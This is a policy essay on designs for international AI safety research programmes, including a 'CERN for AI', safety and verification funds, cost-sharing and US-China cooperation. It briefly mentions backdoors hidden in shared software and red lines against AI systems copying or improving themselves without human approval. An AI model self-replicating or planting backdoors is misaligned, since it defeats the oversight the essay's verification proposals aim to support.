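CERN's convention dates from July 1953 and the laboratory from 1954, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Its first accelerator started work in 1957, seven years after CERN was proposed. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success to a binding treaty, independence from industry and from any single government, and funding that can last for decades. They also credit its single site, its mix of scientific and political delegates, and the visiting scientists who take their skills home. Both are on the board of Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories that wants a similar centre, so they have little reason to dwell on CERN's problems.

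One problem was cost. In 2001, CERN disclosed that its Large Hadron Collider would cost about 850 million francs more than planned, and it cut other research to help pay the difference. Members also want some of their money back as contracts. According to CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*, CERN divides each country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget. A country with a ratio below 1 is "poorly balanced". An AI laboratory would spend much of its budget on chips, most of which come from factories in Taiwan, so almost every member would look poorly balanced.

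The comparison with physics has other limits. An accelerator can be useful for decades, while AI chips are out of date after a few years. CERN also doesn't have to compete with companies that would pay its physicists much more to do the same work.

The Human Frontier Science Program is a simpler model. Japan proposed it at the 1987 G7 summit, and it was awarding grants within about three years. It funds teams whose members work in different countries, and scientists choose the projects on merit, with no national quotas. Its weakness was that it depended on Japan, which provided most of the money in the early years and had to press other members to match its contribution.

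The Global Fund started even faster. Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, called for it in April 2001, and it approved its first grants a year later. But it depends on new pledges every three years, and donors can pledge too little. In 2011 it cancelled a round of grants because it was short of money, and at its November 2025 pledging conference donors promised about $11 billion against a target of $18 billion. American law limits the United States to a third of total contributions, so other donors must give two dollars for each dollar the United States gives. A similar rule could discourage free-riding on a safety fund.

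CGIAR began with four existing research centres, including a rice institute in the Philippines and a maize and wheat centre in Mexico, so it could start without building new ones. Its main problem has been earmarking, where donors fund only the projects they choose. By 2001, more than half of its money was restricted in this way, up from about a third in the early 1990s, and World Bank evaluators warned that this was drawing the centres away from long-term shared research. The Alignment Project has a milder version of this problem, since Canada's contribution went to Canadian projects.

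The IPCC is cheap because its scientific authors are volunteers. Its best-known failure is a claim in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim had no sound scientific basis, but the IPCC withdrew it only in 2010. A full set of IPCC reports takes six or seven years to complete, which would be far too slow for AI. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel already review the science on AI every year, so a new programme would gain little by copying the IPCC.

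### Would a CERN for AI build frontier models?

People who call for a "CERN for AI" want different things. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes between centres that provide computing power for any large AI project, centres that apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and centres that work only on safety. The AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* is of the last kind. It would not have to be an intergovernmental body, since much of the expertise is in companies and non-profits. That paper treats a joint effort to develop frontier AI as a separate institution, and doubts whether that institution could build systems powerful enough to matter without spreading dangerous technology.

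The most detailed plan combines the two. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes an institution that would study interpretability and reliability, then scale the best approaches up into general-purpose AI systems. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, while the institution's own staff would handle work needing tight security. Member countries would control the institution through a board, and two independent groups of experts would advise on whether the work fitted the mission and on the scaling and deployment of models. The first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

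This would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. The money is meant to secure competitive computing infrastructure, according to an earlier report by the International Center for Future Generations. Averaged per year, it is seven to nine times CERN's budget, but only about a quarter of what OpenAI alone expected to spend on computing in 2026. Petropoulos and colleagues argued in early 2025 that the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with relatively modest resources, showed that the richest competitor doesn't always win. That is a fair point about individual breakthroughs, but staying at the frontier year after year is much more expensive.

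A public laboratory that built its own models could study how dangerous behaviour develops during training without asking a company for permission. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that concentrating frontier development in one international institution could also make that development easier to keep safe, if each extra developer brings large risks. But this argument only works if the joint laboratory replaces other developers. A European laboratory would compete with American and Chinese companies rather than replace them, adding one more frontier developer.

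Its funding could also shift its focus away from safety. Petropoulos and colleagues would supplement public money with contributions from companies, income from licensing technology and fees for renting out computing power. Hoos and Irgens also want a European centre, partly to make Europe less dependent on foreign AI, but they think CERN works partly because its funding is purely public. They favour creating the centre by intergovernmental treaty, while Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a Joint Undertaking, a partnership under EU law. A Joint Undertaking would probably be quicker to set up but less independent of EU institutions.

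The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took up the phrase "CERN for AI" at the Paris summit. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* quotes her as wanting to "replicate the success of CERN", and reports that Switzerland might be left out because it is not in the EU. The Commission has since announced large computing centres called gigafactories and a research initiative called RAISE. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it well. Hoos and Irgens are much less impressed, and describe the Commission's AI for Science programme as largely a bundle of ordinary research calls. They seem right that none of this resembles CERN, which has one site, its own treaty and guaranteed contributions.

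### The safety and verification funds

The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 proposed grants instead of a laboratory. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the meeting, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The scientists' full statement, from IDAIS, calls for "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds" to support basic safety research and ways of checking what developers claim.

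Suppose a company tests its new model and reports that the model is no help in making a biological weapon. A government would want to know that the company ran the test properly and on the same model it later released, but the company would not want to hand over the model's weights to prove it. The scientists hope that independent audits, software that keeps a reliable record, and mechanisms built into AI chips could eventually settle such questions without exposing secrets. Governments might later use the same methods to check one another's declarations about large training runs.

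The proposal leaves most practical questions open. It sets no budget, voting rules or process for choosing projects, and a "series" of funds could mean one shared fund or many separate ones. The scientists wanted the funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. Even 1% of private AI investment in 2025 would be about $3.4 billion, several times what governments and donors spent on AI safety that year.

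The statement is also ambiguous about whether companies should pay. Its summary names only governments and philanthropists as funders, but a later passage includes corporations among those who should make the funds possible. Companies could pay without controlling the research if governments collected the money and scientists awarded it, but the statement doesn't discuss this arrangement.

### The Swiss proposal

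Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament's lower house, made the most recent proposal on 25 November 2026. *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026) suggests a decentralised CERN for AI, to which Switzerland would contribute Apertus, an open-source language model, and Alps, a supercomputer in the canton of Ticino. Andrey also wants Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity to become an independent testing centre for AI, and countries to negotiate rules for the largest AI risks in Geneva, as they do for banks in Basel.

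A decentralised CERN would be closer to CGIAR than to CERN itself, because existing centres would work together. This would save years of construction but give up the single site that Hoos and Irgens consider important. Apertus would be useful for research that needs complete access to a model, including its training data, but it is far less capable than the frontier models that cause the most concern. Some contributors to the consultation by GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace said that Switzerland lacked certified computing power for confidential or regulated work, which could include some of the most sensitive safety tests. Andrey does not name other members, a budget or a governing body.

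The proposal has some political support. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported in October that lower-house members from every parliamentary group wanted the Geneva summit to focus on global AI risks. Andrey writes that members from all groups have submitted a motion asking for this kind of ambition and the money to support it, and that the government, after some hesitation, now recommends accepting it. A motion binds the Swiss government only if both chambers of parliament pass it. Andrey does not claim that the motion asks for a CERN for AI, so the government's support for the motion does not necessarily mean it supports a CERN for AI.

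The government was less receptive to a separate motion from Linda de Ventura and 14 other members, which asked the government to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement on severe AI risks. It partly shared their concern but opposed the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). A research programme may therefore be easier for Switzerland to propose in Geneva than a treaty, especially with a former head of CERN running the preparations.

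### Sharing a $1 billion budget

CERN sets most of its members' contributions by national income. CERN's *Scale of Contributions of the Member States for 2011* shows the basic method, which averages each country's net national income over three years and converts it to Swiss francs. Net national income is what a country's residents earn, minus the wear and tear on its buildings and equipment. CERN changed the details in December 2025, but large economies still pay the most. According to CERN, Germany owes 20% of the members' total for 2026, Britain 15% and France 13%. Britain's contribution of 186 million francs is more than twice what it plans to spend each year on its AI Security Institute.

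A global AI safety programme could use a similar formula:

country's payment = total budget × (country's income ÷ combined income of all members)

The example below divides the cost of a $1 billion-a-year programme among twelve countries in proportion to their GDP. It uses rounded 2025 figures for GDP, which is easier to look up than net national income and gives similar shares. Britain's GDP is about $4 trillion out of a combined $78.9 trillion, or 5.1%, so Britain would pay $51 million a year. In the last column, a levy on AI companies provides half the budget.

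| Country | GDP, trillions | All twelve pay | Without the US | Without China | Without either | All twelve, with levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $31.0 | $393m | – | $522m | – | $196m |
| China | $19.5 | $247m | $407m | – | – | $124m |
| Germany | $5.0 | $63m | $104m | $84m | $176m | $32m |
| Japan | $4.3 | $54m | $90m | $72m | $151m | $27m |
| India | $4.1 | $52m | $86m | $69m | $144m | $26m |
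| United Kingdom | $4.0 | $51m | $83m | $67m | $141m | $25m |
| France | $3.4 | $43m | $71m | $57m | $120m | $22m |
| Canada | $2.3 | $29m | $48m | $39m | $81m | $15m |
| Brazil | $2.3 | $29m | $48m | $39m | $81m | $15m |
| South Korea | $1.9 | $24m | $40m | $32m | $67m | $12m |
| Switzerland | $1.0 | $13m | $21m | $17m | $35m | $6m |
| Kenya | $0.14 | $2m | $3m | $2m | $5m | $1m |

If the United States stays out, every other country's contribution rises by about 65%. If China stays out too, the remaining contributions are almost three times as high as in the full group. When Ukraine could not pay 500,000 francs of its 2022 contribution to CERN after the Russian invasion, CERN likewise spread the amount over its member states in proportion to their shares. But that was only about 0.04% of CERN's budget, whereas the United States would provide 39% of the global programme's.

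The other countries could instead keep their original payments and accept a smaller programme. It would have $607 million a year without the United States, $753 million without China and $360 million without either. This option is much more realistic, because finance ministers would not want to pay more each time another country leaves.

There are also fair ways to share costs other than by national income. If payments were based on national income alone, India would pay slightly more than Britain, although the average Indian is far poorer. India's payment would be about a hundred times what it now spends on its programme for safe and trusted AI. The UN gives discounts to countries with low incomes per person and caps any country's share of its regular budget at 22%. The same cap here would reduce the American and Chinese payments to $220 million each and raise Britain's to $79 million.

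If countries paid according to private AI investment, the United States would owe over $800 million, because its companies attracted 83% of the world total in 2025. The American government would probably not agree, particularly if it had one vote out of twelve, as it would under CERN's rules. Weighting votes by contribution would make the programme more attractive to it, but would weaken the claim that the programme was independent of the most powerful countries.

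A levy would put some of the cost on the companies that create the risk. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, so a 1% levy on that spending would raise $500 million from OpenAI alone. If other leading developers also paid, the rate could be much lower. Unlike a donation, a levy is compulsory, so a company couldn't threaten to withdraw its money after an embarrassing result.

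A research programme can't tax anyone, though, so governments would have to collect the levy. The programme would probably lose most of this income if the United States stayed out, because most of the largest developers are American. Other countries could tax the companies' sales in their own markets, but the American government has threatened tariffs over similar taxes on technology firms. Income from a levy would also fall in an AI downturn, so the programme would need reserves to avoid cancelling research halfway through.

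### Which design fits which research?

A pooled grant fund suits alignment theory, interpretability and new ways of verifying developers' claims, because small teams in many places can try different ideas. The Human Frontier Science Program's rules would suit such a fund because they favour international teams and don't guarantee each country grants equal to its contribution.

But a grant fund could not sensibly spend $1 billion a year at the start. The Alignment Project's grants averaged £450,000, or about $600,000. At that size, $1 billion would pay for over 1,600 projects a year, twice the 800 or so applications the Alignment Project received. Funding about 100 good proposals, roughly the number the British institute shortlisted, would cost $60 million.

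A network is better for testing models in many languages, repeating important experiments and helping countries that can't yet do their own tests. The Network of safety institutes already does some of this, and a joint budget could pay for members such as Kenya to do more. CGIAR's history suggests that most of the money should go into a common budget without conditions, because otherwise each government will pay for what it would have funded anyway. Tests that involve dangerous biological details, however, should stay with the few institutes that can protect that information.

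Some experiments need far more computing power than a grant can buy, such as training a large model several times to see whether a safety method keeps working. These experiments could justify a central facility and would account for most of a $1 billion budget. Governments could rent the computers for a few years before deciding whether to build a laboratory. Renting would avoid a long construction project and let them switch to better chips.

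The cheapest useful start would be a grant fund of $60 million a year, which would not need every large country to join. If all twelve countries contributed in proportion to national income, the United States would pay about $24 million a year and Britain $3 million. If the United States and China stayed out, Britain would pay about $8 million, roughly a tenth of what it plans to spend each year on its own institute.

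## Can the United States, China and other rivals do safety research together?

A grant fund could start without the United States and China, but including both would make it more useful because their companies build most of the leading models. The two countries could probably share methods for checking claims about AI systems and agree on common rules for testing them and reporting accidents. Joint work on dangerous abilities would be much riskier for both.

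### Which research can rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four dangers for a country that does safety research with a rival:

- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could reveal secrets about other sensitive technology.
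- It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then judge four areas of research against these dangers.

| Area | Verdict | Main reason | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, or checking claims about AI systems | Easier to share | It mostly confirms what a developer has already declared | Inspectors may learn about chips and security, and a hidden flaw could let a country fake compliance |
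| Protocols, or agreed procedures | Easier to share | They write down what all sides already know | Countries may push for standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and software | Harder to share | The same tools can make AI more capable | Tampering and misuse |
| Evaluations, or tests of a model | Harder to share | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability can also improve it | Leaks about subjects such as cyberattacks |

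Bucknall and colleagues still want governments to cooperate on some work in the harder areas. Joint tests for bias or false answers and general testing software such as Britain's Inspect reveal few secrets.

One model for verification is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. A similar device in a data centre might confirm how much computing power a company had used to train a model without revealing anything else. Such devices are at an early stage of development.

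The analysis covers risks but not benefits, so the safest research to share may not be the most valuable. It also reaches no conclusion about interpretability or most alignment research. Some of this work can also make AI more capable, but researchers already publish a lot of it. Writing a paper with a rival adds little danger beyond that of publishing it, except that the partners also pick up practical know-how.

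None of the authors works at a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might draw the lines differently. Two work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists and has an interest in finding areas for cooperation.

### A safe project and a hazardous one

Suppose American and Chinese universities want to develop a way to prove that a company released the same model its auditors tested. They use small public models and publish all their code. Suppose also that the two governments consider jointly testing whether an unreleased frontier model could attack a power grid.

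| Danger | Proving which model the auditors tested | Testing attacks on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Very small, because the method doesn't change the model | Small, although developers may start training for the test |
| Help for a rival | Small, because both sides get the same method | Large, because the weaker side learns how to get more from its models and measure progress towards a cyberweapon |
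| Leaked secrets | None while the models are public | Large, because a realistic test needs details of how real grids fail |
| Chance to do damage | Moderate; open code and rewards for finding flaws would help | Large, because partners need access to the model and the test systems |

The university project would become riskier if a company started using the method on a frontier model, because the researchers might then need to know about the company's chips and security. The grid test could become safer if the countries replaced the joint evaluation with a shared protocol, under which each ran its own test and they compared only how they define a dangerous result and report uncertainty.

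### Are American and Chinese researchers drifting apart?

American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. China has been the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Yet *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) finds that the two countries have been moving apart since the 2000s. These findings can all be true because two countries that publish so much would produce many joint papers even if their researchers chose partners at random.

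Gallo and colleagues collected about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and counted how many each pair of countries wrote together every year. They then built randomised networks in which each country kept, on average, its number of partner countries and its total number of joint papers, while chance decided the rest. For each pair, they calculated:

z = (actual joint papers − average in the randomised networks) ÷ standard deviation in those networks

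The standard deviation measures how much the number of joint papers varies from one randomised network to another. If chance would produce 1,000 joint papers with a standard deviation of 100, a pair with 700 has a z of −3. Gallo and colleagues count a tie as significant if z averages more than 2 over five years. They did the same for citations, which show whose work researchers use.

Comparing shares of collaborations corrects for countries' size. In 2021, French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians. But France accounted for 15% of Tunisia's collaborations and 5% of Italy's, so its tie with Tunisia was stronger than it looks from the raw count.

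American and Chinese researchers wrote more joint papers over time, but the shortfall from the number expected by chance kept growing. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had no significant tie with each other. Two other ways of randomising the networks supported the finding.

Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the reverse. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. These trends don't establish current loyalties. Indian researchers, for example, still had a significant tie with American ones.

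Political rivalry is probably only part of the explanation, because most of the countries that publish the most AI research are moving apart from one another, and so are the largest producers within Europe, including France and Germany. The data end before the American chip controls of October 2022 and cover all AI research, so they can't show what has happened to safety research since.

Joint research has already advanced AI on both sides. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical. Supporters of cooperation can cite this as a success, and critics as an example of joint work helping a rival.

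### China's safety bodies and the scientists' dialogues

China has no single equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. Members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do their own research. Separately, a think tank under China's industry ministry persuaded 17 companies to sign voluntary safety commitments in 2024. A foreign institute that wants to run a joint test may therefore have to deal with several organisations, and may not know which of them can approve the test.

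In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Gallo and colleagues describe it as a way for China to lead the coordination of AI regulation. Chinese officials have also presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries. The organization could in principle pay for safety research, but the American government is very unlikely to join a body that China leads.

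Scientists have found it easier to agree. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which produced the Venice proposal for safety and verification funds, began in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025. These meetings let scientists explore ideas without committing their governments, but the participants can't grant access to a company's laboratory or promise public money. They also chose to attend, so their agreement is weak evidence of what sceptical officials would accept.

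### Official talks in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the delegations were badly matched because the United States sent technical experts while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the delegations differed because China saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, while the American side treated them as specialised work on managing risks.

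Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks "modest".

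Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials said that talking about safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. The first session took place in September during trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

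If a malfunctioning Chinese AI agent broke into an American network, for example, a quick warning through the channel might keep officials in Washington from mistaking it for a deliberate attack and retaliating. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, which details to share and with whom. This is a good first project because it requires no access to anyone's models.

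US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging general methods is close to the work on protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider easier to share, but techniques that bring out a model's dangerous abilities would be much more sensitive to exchange.

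Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether the AI dialogue also held its planned November session. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. So far they have announced talks, warnings and an exchange of practices, but no joint research budget.

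### What the two governments and Europe will allow

The American government wants to reduce shared risks without losing its lead. In Shenzhen, Trump argued that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberspace. The White House also accuses Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) explains that the accusation seems to rest on American companies' suspicions that Chinese users collected the models' answers through thousands of fake accounts.

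American export controls make a shared computing centre almost impossible for now. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Joint papers are much easier, because American export rules generally exempt published research. Some scientists may still hesitate, because the American government investigated Chinese researchers in the United States under the heavily criticised China Initiative between 2018 and 2022.

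The Chinese government wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson also supported talks with the United States based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Chinese officials see US chip export controls as an attempt to hold back their country's development. They could reasonably object that Chinese scientists can't help with large safety experiments without access to the necessary computers. China has its own restrictions, including laws that limit what data organisations can send abroad.

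*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept chip controls out of their September proposal. This was probably wise, because including them could have blocked agreement on everything else. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute remained unresolved after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina thinks a "sweeping cooperation framework" is unrealistic. She recommends narrow work, such as technical exchanges on testing and exercises in which both sides practise responding to an AI emergency.

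European governments also want to protect sensitive research, but many want scientific ties with China. Gallo and colleagues report that Europe's attempts to fund research jointly with China have had limited success, and that access to projects close to commercial use remains restricted. Guidelines in several countries ask academics to check a partner's military links and consult sanctions lists, but few of these checks consider the details of the technology, according to Bucknall and colleagues. A university might therefore reject a harmless verification project because of who the partner is, or approve a hazardous evaluation because the partner has no military links.

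### Cold War precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety while preparing for war with each other. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. An AI equivalent would be a way to stop models from copying themselves, as long as it didn't reveal how the most capable models work.

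Verification is an even closer parallel. In 1974 the two governments agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the American government doubted that it could check Soviet compliance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The scientists compared seismic readings with measurements from a cable that the shock wave crushed as it spread. The treaty came into force in 1990, after the governments agreed on stronger verification rules.

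The two blocs also shared a standing research institute. In 1972, scientific organisations from twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna to study problems such as energy and pollution. The Reagan administration withdrew American support in the early 1980s, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences kept up a membership with private money. American scientists could continue to take part without their government's support because the institute's members were scientific bodies.

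These precedents have limits. A large nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while a dangerous training run may look like any other work in a data centre. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, but companies own most of the leading AI models and compete to sell access to them. The treaty also took 16 years to come into force, which would be far too long for AI.

### Could middle powers lead a programme?

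Countries such as Canada, France, Japan and Singapore could start a programme without waiting for the United States and China. If the ten smaller countries in the earlier cost-sharing example still paid their original amounts, they would have $360 million a year. They could test models that anyone can download, including Chinese ones, check safeguards in many languages and write a common definition of an AI incident.

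They could also develop verification tools that neither the United States nor China controls. Bucknall and colleagues expect countries to trust such tools more if they help develop them. The programme would therefore have to let American and Chinese scientists inspect the designs and try to break them, even if their governments did not join.

Canada, France and Japan now work more closely with both the United States and China on AI research, which could make them good hosts for joint safety work. Britain has more expertise in testing models, but its researchers now work less closely with China. If its AI Security Institute worked closely with Chinese laboratories, American companies might also become less willing to give it access to unreleased models.

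The programme would be weakest in experiments on the most capable models, because its members have few developers near the frontier and could not match the leading companies' computing power. Even if it published a better safety method, it could not make American or Chinese companies use it.

Member governments would have more influence than the programme itself. The EU can set safety rules for models sold there, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to make the most advanced AI chips. Threatening to withhold those machines could push a developer to cooperate, but it could also bring trade retaliation and make the programme look like part of one bloc. Governments that want scientists from both sides to take part would do better to keep such threats separate from the research.
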